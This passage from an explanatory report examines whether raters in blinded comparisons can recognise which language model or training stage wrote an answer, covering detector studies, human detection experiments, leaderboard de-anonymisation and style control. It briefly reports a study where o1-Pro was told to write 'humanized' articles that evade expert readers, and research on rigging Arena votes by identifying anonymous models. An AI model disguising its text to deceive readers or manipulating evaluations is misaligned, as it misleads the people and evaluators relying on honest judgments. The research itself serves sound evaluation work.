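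They also tested whether two detectors could tell each version's text from human writing. GPTZero is a commercial detector trained on labelled examples, and Fast-DetectGPT uses how predictable a text is to a language model. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task and detector | Base | After SFT | After PPO |
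|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Answering technical questions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Answering technical questions, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On the instruction task, both detectors improved at each training stage, which fits the claim in the paper's summary that RLHF makes text easier to detect. On the technical questions, which came from Stack Exchange and often involved computer code, both detectors did worse after PPO than after SFT. Each score is based on only 100 machine texts and 100 human ones. The human texts for the instruction task were expert answers to biomedical questions, so they also differed from the machine texts in topic. This difference affects how high the scores are more than how much they rise from one stage to the next.

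A detector of this kind distinguishes machine text from human text, not one version of a model from another. But if preference training makes a model's text less like human writing, that text also differs from what the model produced before the training. The instruction results are consistent with such a change.

### Opposite directions

Tuning can reduce a model's use of some stylistic features rather than increase it. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B for essays of about 1,000 words on the same ten topics. The base model's essays contained 28 headings, bullet points and similar marks, and 4 em dashes. The tuned model's essays contained 5 such marks and no em dashes.

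The sample is small, with ten essays from each version, and the count of four dashes in 8,186 words could easily have been two or seven. The drop in formatting is harder to attribute to chance. It conflicts with the common view that assistants format their answers heavily, and with Sun and colleagues' finding that base models write mostly plain text. The prompts probably explain much of the conflict, since a base model asked for an essay may continue as though writing a web document with headings. In a comparison that uses essay prompts, a rater who takes headings as a sign of the tuned model could guess wrong more often than right.

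Tuning also affects style differently from company to company. Freeburg counted em dashes in unrestricted essays by 12 tuned models. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 3.5, and two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. Freeburg argues that models learn to use em dashes from web text full of formatting marks and that preference training then amplifies or removes the tendency. The counts are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base models needed for comparison.

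A prompt's wording also affects which habits appear. When Freeburg asked for flowing prose without formatting, Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell to 0.2 dashes per 1,000 words, while GPT-4.1's fell only to 9.1. An evaluation that asks every model for plain prose would therefore hide this habit in Claude but not in GPT-4.1.

### Hedging and refusals

Hedging is one of the habits people most often associate with assistants, but it has the least evidence on how it changes between training stages. None of the checkpoint comparisons described above counts hedges. Qiu and colleagues included opening and closing remarks among their 25 features, but no measure of caution. They also filtered out refusals before measuring, because a refusal doesn't answer the question.

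The existing evidence compares models from different companies. Sun and colleagues showed four language models pairs of unlabeled answers by ChatGPT and Claude and had each model describe how the two differed. Claude described Claude's answers as cautious, quick to acknowledge limitations and inclined to open with disclaimers. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini described Claude's answers as concise and direct and did not mention caution. Two years later, the models that Desai and colleagues questioned named hedging as a mark of GPT. The evidence therefore doesn't establish which assistant hedges more, let alone at which stage of training it learned to.

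Raters could probably use refusals to tell a preference-trained model from a base model, which is unlikely to produce a stock apology. Refusals would be less useful for telling apart two later checkpoints if both had learned the same apology from the same SFT examples.

### Which signatures last

Individual stylistic habits can disappear within a year. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026, used 1.4 em dashes per 1,000 words in Freeburg's unrestricted essays, about a seventh of GPT-4.1's rate. It used no headings, lists or bold type. A rater who had learned to recognize OpenAI's models by their em dashes in 2025 would have needed different cues for GPT-5.4.

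Other kinds of difference have lasted and grown. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models from 2024 to 2026, including GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on the same 279 questions. Two answers from the same model differed in whether they used headings 8.0% of the time, compared with 40.4% for two answers from different models. The figures were 6.8% and 32.4% for opening remarks, and 10.0% and 30.4% for closing remarks. Answers from different models were almost as close in meaning as answers from the same model.

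The team compared one model per year from each of five open families: Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite. Between 2024 and 2026, differences between the families grew by 169% in closing remarks, 85% in opening remarks, 78% in vocabulary variety and about a third in length. Differences in whether they used lists shrank by 40%. Most models also became more consistent with themselves. These are mostly small models, and their sizes changed from year to year, so the trend may not hold for the largest assistants.

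People may not notice these lasting differences. The same team asked eight people to rate how similar pairs of answers were in form. Whether both answers used lists was the best predictor of their ratings, and matching opening or closing remarks had little to do with them. Readers therefore seem to give little weight to the habits that now separate models most sharply, at least when nobody has asked them to identify the model.

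### Before and after preference training

To measure the effect of preference training, a developer should compare the checkpoints just before and just after it, usually an SFT model and a DPO or PPO model. These two are much more alike than a base model and an assistant, because both answer the question, sound like assistants, and have learned nearly all the same things.

None of these studies trained a classifier on such a pair, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The PPO model's answer about the cactus began almost word for word like the SFT model's, and DPO changed the variety of the Think version of OLMo 3 only a little. But the PPO answer was about twice as long, so a rater who sees the two side by side could guess from length alone which came later. In the Instruct version of OLMo 3, DPO removed 23% of the base model's variety, which suggests that a classifier could detect the change.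 Preference training is therefore probably easier to recognize in some developers' pipelines than in others, and accuracy measured on one pipeline would be a poor guide to accuracy on another.

Recognition can still matter when it happens less often. If raters identified the preference-trained answer in 60% of pairs and nothing else in the earlier calculation changed, that model's win rate would rise by 2 points instead of 9.4. But the true difference between an SFT model and its preference-trained successor is probably also smaller than that between a base model and an assistant, so 2 points could be a larger share of it.

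The missing test would be easy to run because the SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 are public. Giving both versions of each model the same prompts and sampling settings would remove the doubt about the 96.8% figure.

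## How well human readers recognize machine text and particular models

A model's style unblinds a rater only if the rater notices it. Researchers have tested human readers many times, but mostly on whether they can tell machine text from human writing. A blinded comparison of language models can involve any of three tasks:

- **Human or machine:** did a person or a language model write this text?
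- **Which model:** did Claude, Gemini or some other model write it?
- **Which training stage:** did the model write it before or after preference training?

Readers who can quickly and accurately recognize chatbot prose may still be unable to tell which chatbot wrote it.

### Readers who do no better than chance

In early experiments, most people could only guess whether a text was written by a human or a machine. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed non-experts stories, news articles and recipes written by people and by GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models. Without training, the readers could not tell GPT-3's texts from human ones. The team then tried training readers briefly with detailed instructions, annotated examples or paired examples. Accuracy rose to 55% at most, and the improvement was not significant across the three kinds of text.

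Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), asked people to judge whether a person or a language model had written short self-introductions. Participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, and a cash reward for correct answers barely helped. However, they agreed with one another more often than chance, so they must have relied on the same mistaken rules. Many took first-person pronouns and a warm tone as signs of a human writer, although a language model can easily produce both.

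Shared mistakes of this kind could bias a comparison of models. If raters believe that warm answers come from the less trained model, but preference training has actually made the model warmer, they would guess correctly less than half the time. By the earlier formula, raters who expected more from the preference-trained model would then lower its win rate.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a study of news, also found that readers could not reliably tell human from machine text. Its 1,054 participants rated passages on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human, and gave human and machine passages nearly the same ratings. The evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because about 98% of the passages were machine-written, leaving few human ones for comparison. The paper's figures also conflict, since it reports 2,318 judgments in all, about two per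 person, but a minimum of five passages per person. The six models were old by 2026, the newest being GPT-4o.

People do little better in live conversation. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), 786 participants worked on tasks by text chat in groups of three, some of which included AI agents, and then judged whether each teammate was human. Their sensitivity (d′, or "d-prime") was 0.117, with a confidence interval that included zero. Sensitivity measures how much more readily people answer "AI" for an AI than for a human, and is zero when they can't tell the two apart. At a d′ of 0.117, an unbiased judge who sees equal numbers of each would be right about 52% of the time.

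In *Human or Not?*, an online game with more than 1.5 million users, players recognized bots 60% of the time after two-minute chats. The game's designers gave the bots backstories, slang and deliberate imperfections (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026, *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*). A model in an ordinary evaluation writes in its usual assistant style, so raters may find it easier to recognize than these bots.

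### Readers who use chatbots for writing

Some readers identify machine text far better than chance. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired freelancers to read 300 nonfiction articles in five batches of 60. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. A language model wrote a counterpart to each, with the same title, subtitle and approximate length, so that readers could not use the topic as a clue. The readers saw the articles in random order and were not told about the pairing or which of their answers were right. They labelled each article as human or machine, rated their confidence, highlighted their clues and explained their decision in a paragraph.

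Five people read the first batch of articles. One, who edited machine-generated text every day, classified them almost perfectly. The other four either never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. These four flagged 56.7% of the machine articles as machine-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. Yet they rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average.

The team then recruited four more people with backgrounds like the successful reader's, and all four did well. On this batch, the five experts flagged 92.7% of the machine articles and about 4% of the human ones. Luck probably doesn't explain the results, because the team chose these four for their experience rather than their test scores.

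The experts then read the other four batches, two of which the team had designed to fool them. In one, the machine articles had been paraphrased an extra time. For the other, the team paid the experts to list the clues they used and compiled the lists into a guidebook. The team gave the guidebook to o1-Pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, and told it to write articles that would get past a reader using the guidebook. Russell and colleagues call these articles "humanized".

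| Source of the 30 machine articles | Caught by the majority of experts | Caught by the best expert | Caught by the weakest expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |
| o1-Pro | 96.7% | 100% | 16.7% |
| o1-Pro, humanized | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The experts' majority vote got 1 of the 300 articles wrong, judging a machine article to be human. Individual experts were right about 91% of the time, averaged over all five batches. The individual figure is more relevant to blinding, since each vote in a comparison of models comes from one rater and any bias acts on that rater's judgment.

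### What the experts noticed

Vocabulary was the most common clue, appearing in 53.1% of the experts' explanations. They looked for particular words that language models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the non-experts treated any fancy word as suspicious. Sentence structure came next, at 35.9%, and included the habit of listing exactly three things. Experts also mentioned flawless grammar, a lack of surprise or humour, and quotations that all sounded alike. The non-experts wrongly expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than machines.

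Paraphrasing did not remove the vocabulary clue. When experts correctly identified a paraphrased article, they mentioned typical AI words in 88% of their explanations, compared with 69.8% for ordinary GPT-4o articles. The guidebook worked better. When experts correctly identified a humanized article, they mentioned vocabulary in 42.3% of their explanations, compared with 57.1% for ordinary o1-Pro articles. They were also less confident about the humanized articles, but they found other clues, such as titles like "Dr." and "Prof.", which these articles used much more often than human journalists do.

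The expert who caught none of the humanized articles had relied on informal language, taking contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, but o1-Pro often used both. The same rule had not hurt the expert's accuracy with the earlier models.

### Experience with the right kind of text

The experts' advantage came from knowing what machine text looks like. Familiarity with human writing in a field doesn't seem to be enough. In a survey reported in *LLM or Human?* (2026), peer reviewers in human–computer interaction did not do significantly better than chance at judging who had written research abstracts. In *ArguGPT* (2023), 43 people with long experience of English learners' essays recognized 77% of the human essays but only 52% of the machine ones. They knew the mistakes learners make, and they often took GPT-2's clumsy essays for students' work.

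In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 researchers and practitioners who worked with language models tried to tell human from machine text in their native languages. They were right 87.6% of the time on average across nine languages. Five of them compared Chinese answers by people and by GPT-4o, and each scored 99% or 100%.

Accuracy varied widely with the kind of text. For Vietnamese, it was 80.3% on news but 50.7% on Wikipedia articles, a difference Wang and colleagues attribute to the large amount of Wikipedia text in models' training data. Accuracy was also more than 20 points lower in some tests that showed participants one text at a time instead of a human and a machine text side by side, but those tests also used different texts. If the format explains part of that gap, raters recognize machine text more easily in the usual pairwise comparisons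 than they would when rating single answers.

Professional annotators are probably more like Russell and colleagues' experts than like the general public, because they read model output daily and have to notice how answers differ. Reading a lot of it may not be enough, since the non-experts included people who used language models for purposes other than writing. Practice during the work might help. In *ArguGPT*, accuracy rose from 61.6% in the first round to 67.7% in the second, and Loth and colleagues found that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 judgments, then declined after about 30. None of these studies tested professional annotators, so how accurate they are has to be inferred.

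Online crowd workers may be experienced too. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, estimated that under 10% of participants in a 2025 survey on Prolific, and over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, had used a language model to write at least one of their answers. If raters hand their judgments over to a chatbot in the same way, their own ability to recognize machine text no longer matters, because the strongest chatbots can already name the company behind most texts from the three largest developers.

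### Noticing without being asked

The experts knew their task was to catch machine text, but a rater choosing the more helpful answer may not think about its source at all. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) offers some evidence on how often readers suspect AI unprompted. In 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books, 4.4% of reviewers clearly suspected that AI had written the book. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI, but that category had only 37 reviews.

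Some reviewers had concrete evidence, such as leftover chatbot replies. Others used "AI-generated" as a complaint about shallow writing. Nobody knows how many of the suspicions were correct. The 4.4% doesn't carry over directly to people hired to compare chatbots, because they know that machines wrote what they are reading, while most readers of a gardening book have no reason to wonder who wrote it.

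### Accuracy and the base rate

A percentage of correct guesses means little without the base rate, the share of texts that came from each source. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) prepared three versions of each of 96 counselling transcripts. The client's words stayed the same, while the therapist's replies came from a psychiatrist, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemma 3 27B. Two other psychiatrists, who knew that two thirds of the transcripts involved a language model, judged all 288 and were right 56% of the time.

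The psychiatrists were right 56% of the time, while always answering "AI" would have been right 67% of the time. They answered "AI" for 57% of Gemini's transcripts, 60% of Gemma's and 51% of the human ones, or 56% overall. Random guessing with the same share of "AI" answers would have been right 52% of the time, so the psychiatrists may have picked up a little information from the transcripts rather than been misled by them. But the differences between the three rates were not significant, and the psychiatrists' guesses hardly agreed with each other.

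The way the team made the transcripts may have helped hide the models, because each model wrote every reply after reading the human therapist's earlier replies and never saw its own. Tian's classifier experiments showed that a model tends to imitate the style of earlier replies in a conversation.

Recognition rates are clearer when reported separately for AI and human sources. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), people who had debated an AI recognized it about three times in four, but people who had debated another person were right only about half the time, often mistaking the human for an AI. The two rates average roughly 62%, so the first figure alone overstates how well people could tell AI from human opponents.

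When raters see one answer from each version of a model in random order, the base rate is 50%, so always choosing the left answer is no better than chance at identifying the preference-trained version. When a study shows one answer at a time, researchers need to report how often each model appeared because the base rate depends on it.

### Naming the model

There is much less evidence on whether people can tell one model from another. The clearest figure comes from Sun and colleagues, who built the five-model classifier. When they tried to tell just two models apart themselves, they were right only 60% to 70% of the time, against 50% by chance, according to Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*. The announcement doesn't name the two models or give the number of texts they read. In the earlier calculation, accuracy in that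 range added 2 to 4 points to a win rate.

Wang and colleagues also list an earlier test in which four frequent users of language models judged texts from sources that included GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The test had four possible answers, so chance would be 25%, and the users scored between 10.4% and 27.4%. The list doesn't name the four categories, so some of the errors may have been confusing human text with machine text rather than one model with another.

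The skill of Russell and colleagues' experts at detecting machine text probably doesn't transfer well to identifying which model wrote it. Three of them had never used Claude but caught at least 96.7% of its articles, because Claude and ChatGPT shared many of the habits they looked for. Those shared habits can't distinguish the two models. A fourth expert, also new to Claude, relied more on the words that ChatGPT overuses, and caught only 80% of Claude's articles while wrongly flagging 30% of the human ones in the same batch.

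### Picking the preference-trained answer

The evidence is weakest on whether raters can tell which answer came from the preference-trained version of a model. None of these studies showed readers answers from two checkpoints of one model and asked which came later, and many did not use a base model.

Automatic detectors offer only indirect evidence of whether readers can tell two versions of a model apart, because they compare each version with human writing, not with the other version. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), a detector separated a base model's text from human writing with 97.33% accuracy, and text from DPO-trained versions perfectly. But if both versions use "testament" and list things in threes, a reader could correctly label every answer as machine-written and still have to guess which answers came from the later version.

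How well raters can tell two checkpoints apart probably depends on which two they compare. Experienced readers may find it about as easy to tell a base model from an assistant as to tell human from machine text, and could plausibly be right nine times out of ten. An SFT model and its preference-trained successor are much more alike. Unless preference training has made the answers noticeably longer, most raters would probably be right less often than the 60% to 70% that Sun and colleagues reported for two different models.

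Annotators who rate successive versions of one model for months could be an exception. They would see the same two styles side by side many times, and any remark from the developer about which version was newer would give them feedback that Russell and colleagues' experts never received.

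## Anonymous public leaderboards and their corrections for style

The largest blinded comparisons of language models take place on public websites, where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which began as a PhD research project at UC Berkeley, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, reported more than 240,000 votes in the site's first months. By January 2025, a public record of about 1.7 million votes was available to Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) for *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*.

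### From hidden names to a ranking

When a user submits a prompt, the site picks two models at random and shows their answers side by side. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the user votes for one or calls a tie. It throws out votes on answers that mention a model's name.

To turn the votes into a ranking, the site fits the Bradley–Terry model described earlier. In the version that leaderboards use, each model has a coefficient β, which is the natural logarithm of its strength *s*. The probability that model A beats model B is

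P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, so two models with equal coefficients each win half the time. The software finds the coefficients that make the recorded votes most probable, then rescales them so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one and a gap of 100 points means a win rate of about 64%. Arena now shows each model's rank alongside the best and worst ranks it could have, given the uncertainty in all the scores.

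A model's β reflects whatever led people to vote for it. If voters recognize a famous model and favour it for its reputation, this formula can only count that preference as strength.

### Programs that identify the anonymous models

Two 2025 studies of leaderboard security tested whether a program could identify the models behind the anonymous answers. Their accuracy figures also measure how recognizable the answers are.

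In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a team from Google and four universities gave the same prompts to 22 models from the leaderboard and collected 50 answers per model to each prompt. For each target model and prompt, they trained a simple classifier to separate the target's answers from a random mixture of the other models' answers. Half the answers came from the target, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

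On ordinary English prompts, a classifier that used only how often each word appeared was right for 92.0% to 95.8% of the answers, depending on the target model. One that used only the number of words in each answer was right for 67.2% to 77.7%. The models were even easier to identify from their answers to prompts in mathematics, coding and languages other than English, and accuracy passed 95% on the easiest kind of prompt. A voter could hardly match these figures, because each classifier was trained on 80 answers to the same prompt used to test it.

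Min and colleagues trained classifiers on the harder task of choosing among 25 models, using answers to 4,000 prompts per model, and tested them on prompts absent from the training data. The classifiers' first choice was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 4% by chance, and the right model was among their top five choices 97.3% of the time. The researchers also collected answers by three of the models from the live site. The classifiers named the right model for 161 of the 180 answers to new prompts, so the site's software did little to disguise the models. These models are old by now, but Ko and colleagues found newer ones no harder to tell apart.

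Neither team tested people. Unlike most hired raters, voters on these sites learn the models' names after every vote, so each vote gives them a labelled example of two models' styles. Few people vote often enough to learn much this way, at least on SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard run by the data-labelling company Scale AI. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), about 60% of voters had taken part in three comparisons or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 comparisons accounted for 95.3% of all activity. Many of these voters may still know the models from elsewhere.

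SEAL Showdown interrupts an ordinary conversation and shows two possible next replies without model names, one from the model the user has been talking to and one from a randomly chosen rival. The user may recognize the current model's style from the conversation, and may have chosen that model by name. Scale AI's ranking formula includes a term that cancels any average advantage or handicap from being the model already in the conversation, but the term can't show whether recognition was the cause.

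Arena has done something similar since March 2026, turning a tenth of its one-on-one chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat had an advantage in these comparisons, and the site now corrects for it with an extra term. The entry gives no cause. Some users may have recognized the company whose model they had been using. Others may like how that company's models write, or prefer a reply that matches the rest of the conversation.

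### A blind test with the formatting switched off

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and many users complained that the new model was cold. An anonymous developer then built a website where people could compare unlabelled answers from the two. Visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, picked the better answer in each, and learned at the end which model they had favoured. According to VentureBeat, the tool drew more than 213,000 views within about two weeks of GPT-5's launch.

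The developer had told both models to write short answers without formatting, "because else its too easy to see which one is which". This is one person's judgment, but it agrees with the classifier results on layout, and the developer had presumably looked at many pairs.

The instruction probably made the models harder, but not impossible, to recognize. A similar request had lowered the accuracy of Sun and colleagues' classifier by only about 5 points. GPT-4o's warmer tone, which its admirers missed in GPT-5, could also come through in plain text. The website apparently didn't ask visitors to guess which model wrote each answer, so nobody knows how many could tell. The instruction also changed what was being tested, because people voted on short, plain answers instead of the ones ChatGPT would normally have given them.

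VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5, but it did not say how many people had posted. This is weak evidence of what visitors as a whole preferred. People who had campaigned for GPT-4o's return had a reason to post results that supported their view, and people surprised by their results also had a reason to post, while those with an even split had little reason to. Individual results were also noisy. Someone with no preference who voted in five rounds would still appear to have a favourite, and would favour it by 4–1 or 5–0 more than a third of the time.

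### The style-control formula

The developer of that test removed formatting before anyone voted. Leaderboards usually leave the answers alone and adjust the ranking afterwards, a method called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it on Chatbot Arena, which the LMSYS research group then ran. The method adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ_length·z_length + γ_headers·z_headers + γ_lists·z_lists + γ_bold·z_bold)

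- **β_A and β_B** are the strengths of the two models, as before, but after allowing for the measured features of style.
- **Each z** is the difference between the two answers in one feature. For length, LMSYS takes (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B) and rescales it, so that z = 1 means a difference of one standard deviation across all the comparisons. Headers, lists and bold passages work the same way.
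- **Each γ** is the amount that a difference of one standard deviation in that feature adds to the log-odds of A winning. The odds themselves are multiplied by e^γ.

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33 on this measure, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02.

The software estimates the β and γ coefficients together, and it can separate them because a model's answers vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose model A usually writes more than model B but sometimes writes less. If A wins more often when its answer is longer, the fit attributes that difference to γ_length. β_A reflects only the part of A's success that the style terms don't explain.

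From the arena's votes, LMSYS estimated the style coefficient γ at 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had about 28% higher odds of winning, since e^0.249 is 1.28.

In an invented example, a preference-trained model wins 60% of votes against its SFT predecessor. The table shows how much longer and more heavily formatted its answers are.

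| Feature | Difference (z) | Coefficient (γ) | Contribution (γ × z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.0 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| Lists | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Headers | 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| Bold | 1.0 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Total | | | 0.311 |

A win rate of 60% corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.405. Subtracting the 0.311 for style leaves 0.094, which corresponds to a win rate of σ(0.094), or about 52%. On the arena's scale, the preference-trained model's lead shrinks from 70 points to 16, and length accounts for four fifths of the reduction. The example assumes that every comparison has the average difference in style, whereas the real fit uses each comparison's own difference.

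### What the adjustment changes

Style control reordered much of the leaderboard in 2024, though ChatGPT-4o stayed first. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

The individual coefficients are less informative than the new ranking. Long answers tend to have more lists and headings, so length and formatting share much of their association with winning, which is divided between their coefficients. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times its value with length included.

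A French study shows the same overlap on a more recent set of models. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs and where Zilinskas works. They left out ties and measured each answer as it stood when the user voted. They measured formatting, length and properties of the language such as readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. The table gives the increase in an answer's odds of winning for one standard deviation more of each feature.

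| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

The last column uses the 127,092 votes for which the team had every measurement. On the same votes, the figure for bold was 20.4% when controlling only for the other formatting features, and adding length and language reduced it to 11.0%. Between two otherwise equal answers, 20.4% better odds would mean winning 54.6% of the time, and 11.0% better odds would mean winning 52.6%.

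Vocabulary was more strongly associated with winning than any kind of formatting was. Answers whose vocabulary was one standard deviation more varied, by a measure that barely depends on length, had 16.8% higher odds of winning. Vocabulary is one of the features on which model families increasingly differ, but the usual style control has no term for it.

The ranking therefore depends heavily on which features the formula includes. With formatting, length and language all included, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. Compar:IA's own live leaderboard controls for length and formatting by default. On 27 July 2026, this control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

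Scale AI found a similar preference for longer answers on SEAL Showdown. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. (Users could also call a tie.) These raw figures also reflect differences between the models that write long and short answers. When Scale AI controlled for length, Markdown formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 1st to 4th and GPT-5 Chat rose from 2nd to 1st. When it controlled for formatting alone, OpenAI's o3 rose from 9th to 5th, because the interface Scale AI used to access o3 often returned plain text.

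Voters also respond to tone. Arena extended its formula to include emoji counts and each answer's tone, which a Gemini model graded from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued manner, rose.

It is harder to show that an adjusted ranking is more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven capability benchmarks that do not use votes. Controlling for formatting slightly lowered the agreement with all seven, although each difference could be due to chance. On the broadest benchmark, which covered 38 of the models, the rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after controlling for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. The comparison left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, whose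 positions had changed most on the live site.

An experiment with a single model is more encouraging. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in different styles and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers with those of a fixed rival. Asking for more detail raised the model's score from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8, slightly below the ordinary version's 41.7.

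But if style control had removed the effect of style and nothing else, the same model's five versions should have scored about the same. Their scores still ranged from 34.9 to 41.7 with the control, compared with 37.5 to 53.5 without it. The lowest score with the control went to the version that Li and colleagues told to use more formatting, which had scored about the same as the ordinary version without the control. The control may have overcorrected for formatting that the judge had not rewarded, unless the instruction made the answers worse in some other way.

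### Liking a feature and recognizing its author

Style control is estimated from votes, which don't record why voters chose an answer. A voter may pick the more heavily formatted answer because they prefer the formatting or because it reveals which answer came from the preference-trained model. Both kinds of vote raise the coefficients for headers and bold by the same amount, so style control subtracts both effects. Whether it should subtract ordinary preference depends on what the developer wants to measure.

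Style control also misses recognition based on features outside the formula, such as wording. Wording was enough for Sun and colleagues' classifier to identify most answers. If voters recognize a model as easily in its short answers as in its long ones, their bonus for it doesn't change with length, and the fit includes that bonus in the model's β. If the raters in the earlier calculation had guessed from wording alone, nearly all of the 4 points they added to the preference-trained model's win rate would remain in a style-controlled ranking.

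The adjusted score may therefore be too low for a model whose formatting voters found useful, and too high for one whose phrasing they recognized and trusted.

Scale AI's control for loading time provides weak evidence that beliefs about the source affect votes. Both replies on SEAL Showdown appear word by word as the models produce them, so users can see which is slower. After controlling for length and formatting, Scale AI found that users favoured the slower reply. It suggests that users unconsciously take the delay as a sign of more thorough work. If so, the coefficient for loading time measures users' expectations about slower replies. It could also reflect better answers, since a model may take longer because it is working through the prompt more carefully. Scale AI acknowledges that its formula may omit such causes.

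In Zilinskas and colleagues' formatting-only analysis of the French votes, bold text raised the odds of winning by 30.1% when the user voted after a single exchange, but by only 7.4% after a longer conversation. They suggest that formatting helps voters find the main points of an answer and matters less once voters have seen how each model handles follow-up questions. Recognition could produce the same pattern if voters at first identify a model by its layout and later by its phrasing. Users also choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

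Zilinskas and colleagues propose that arenas randomly add or remove formatting while keeping the content of an answer the same. This would show how much formatting alone changes votes, whereas in existing data formatting is confounded with length, quality and model identity. To learn whether formatting changes votes by pleasing voters or by identifying the model, an arena would also have to ask voters which model they think wrote each answer before it reveals the names.

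## How labels and descriptions change human ratings of the same output

Leaderboard voters may choose an answer because they like it or because they recognize its author, and their votes alone don't distinguish these reasons. Researchers can separate the two by giving different raters the same answer and telling them different things about who or what wrote it. Because the text is identical, any systematic difference in the ratings must come from what the researchers told the raters.

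### What a false label measures

Suppose one group of raters sees the rambling answer about cooked beans under the heading "base model" and the bulleted answer under "finished assistant". A second group sees the same answers with the headings swapped, and a control group sees no headings. If the bulleted answer wins more often under its true heading than under the false one, the headings have changed votes.

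This design measures *q* × *d*, which the earlier bias formula had to assume. This product is the share of raters who expect the preference-trained model to be better (*q*) multiplied by the shift in their votes (*d*). Raters who believe a correct label are always right about the source, so that model's win rate rises by *q* × *d*. Raters who believe a swapped label are always wrong, so it falls by the same amount. Half the gap in win rate between the two groups is therefore *q* × *d*, which the earlier calculation set at 10 points.

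A rater who works out which answer came from the newer model may be less sure of it than one who reads it on a label. A label also draws attention to the source and may hint at what the researchers are studying. Label experiments measure how much a belief about the source changes ratings, but not how often raters form such a belief on their own.

### "Human" and "AI" as labels

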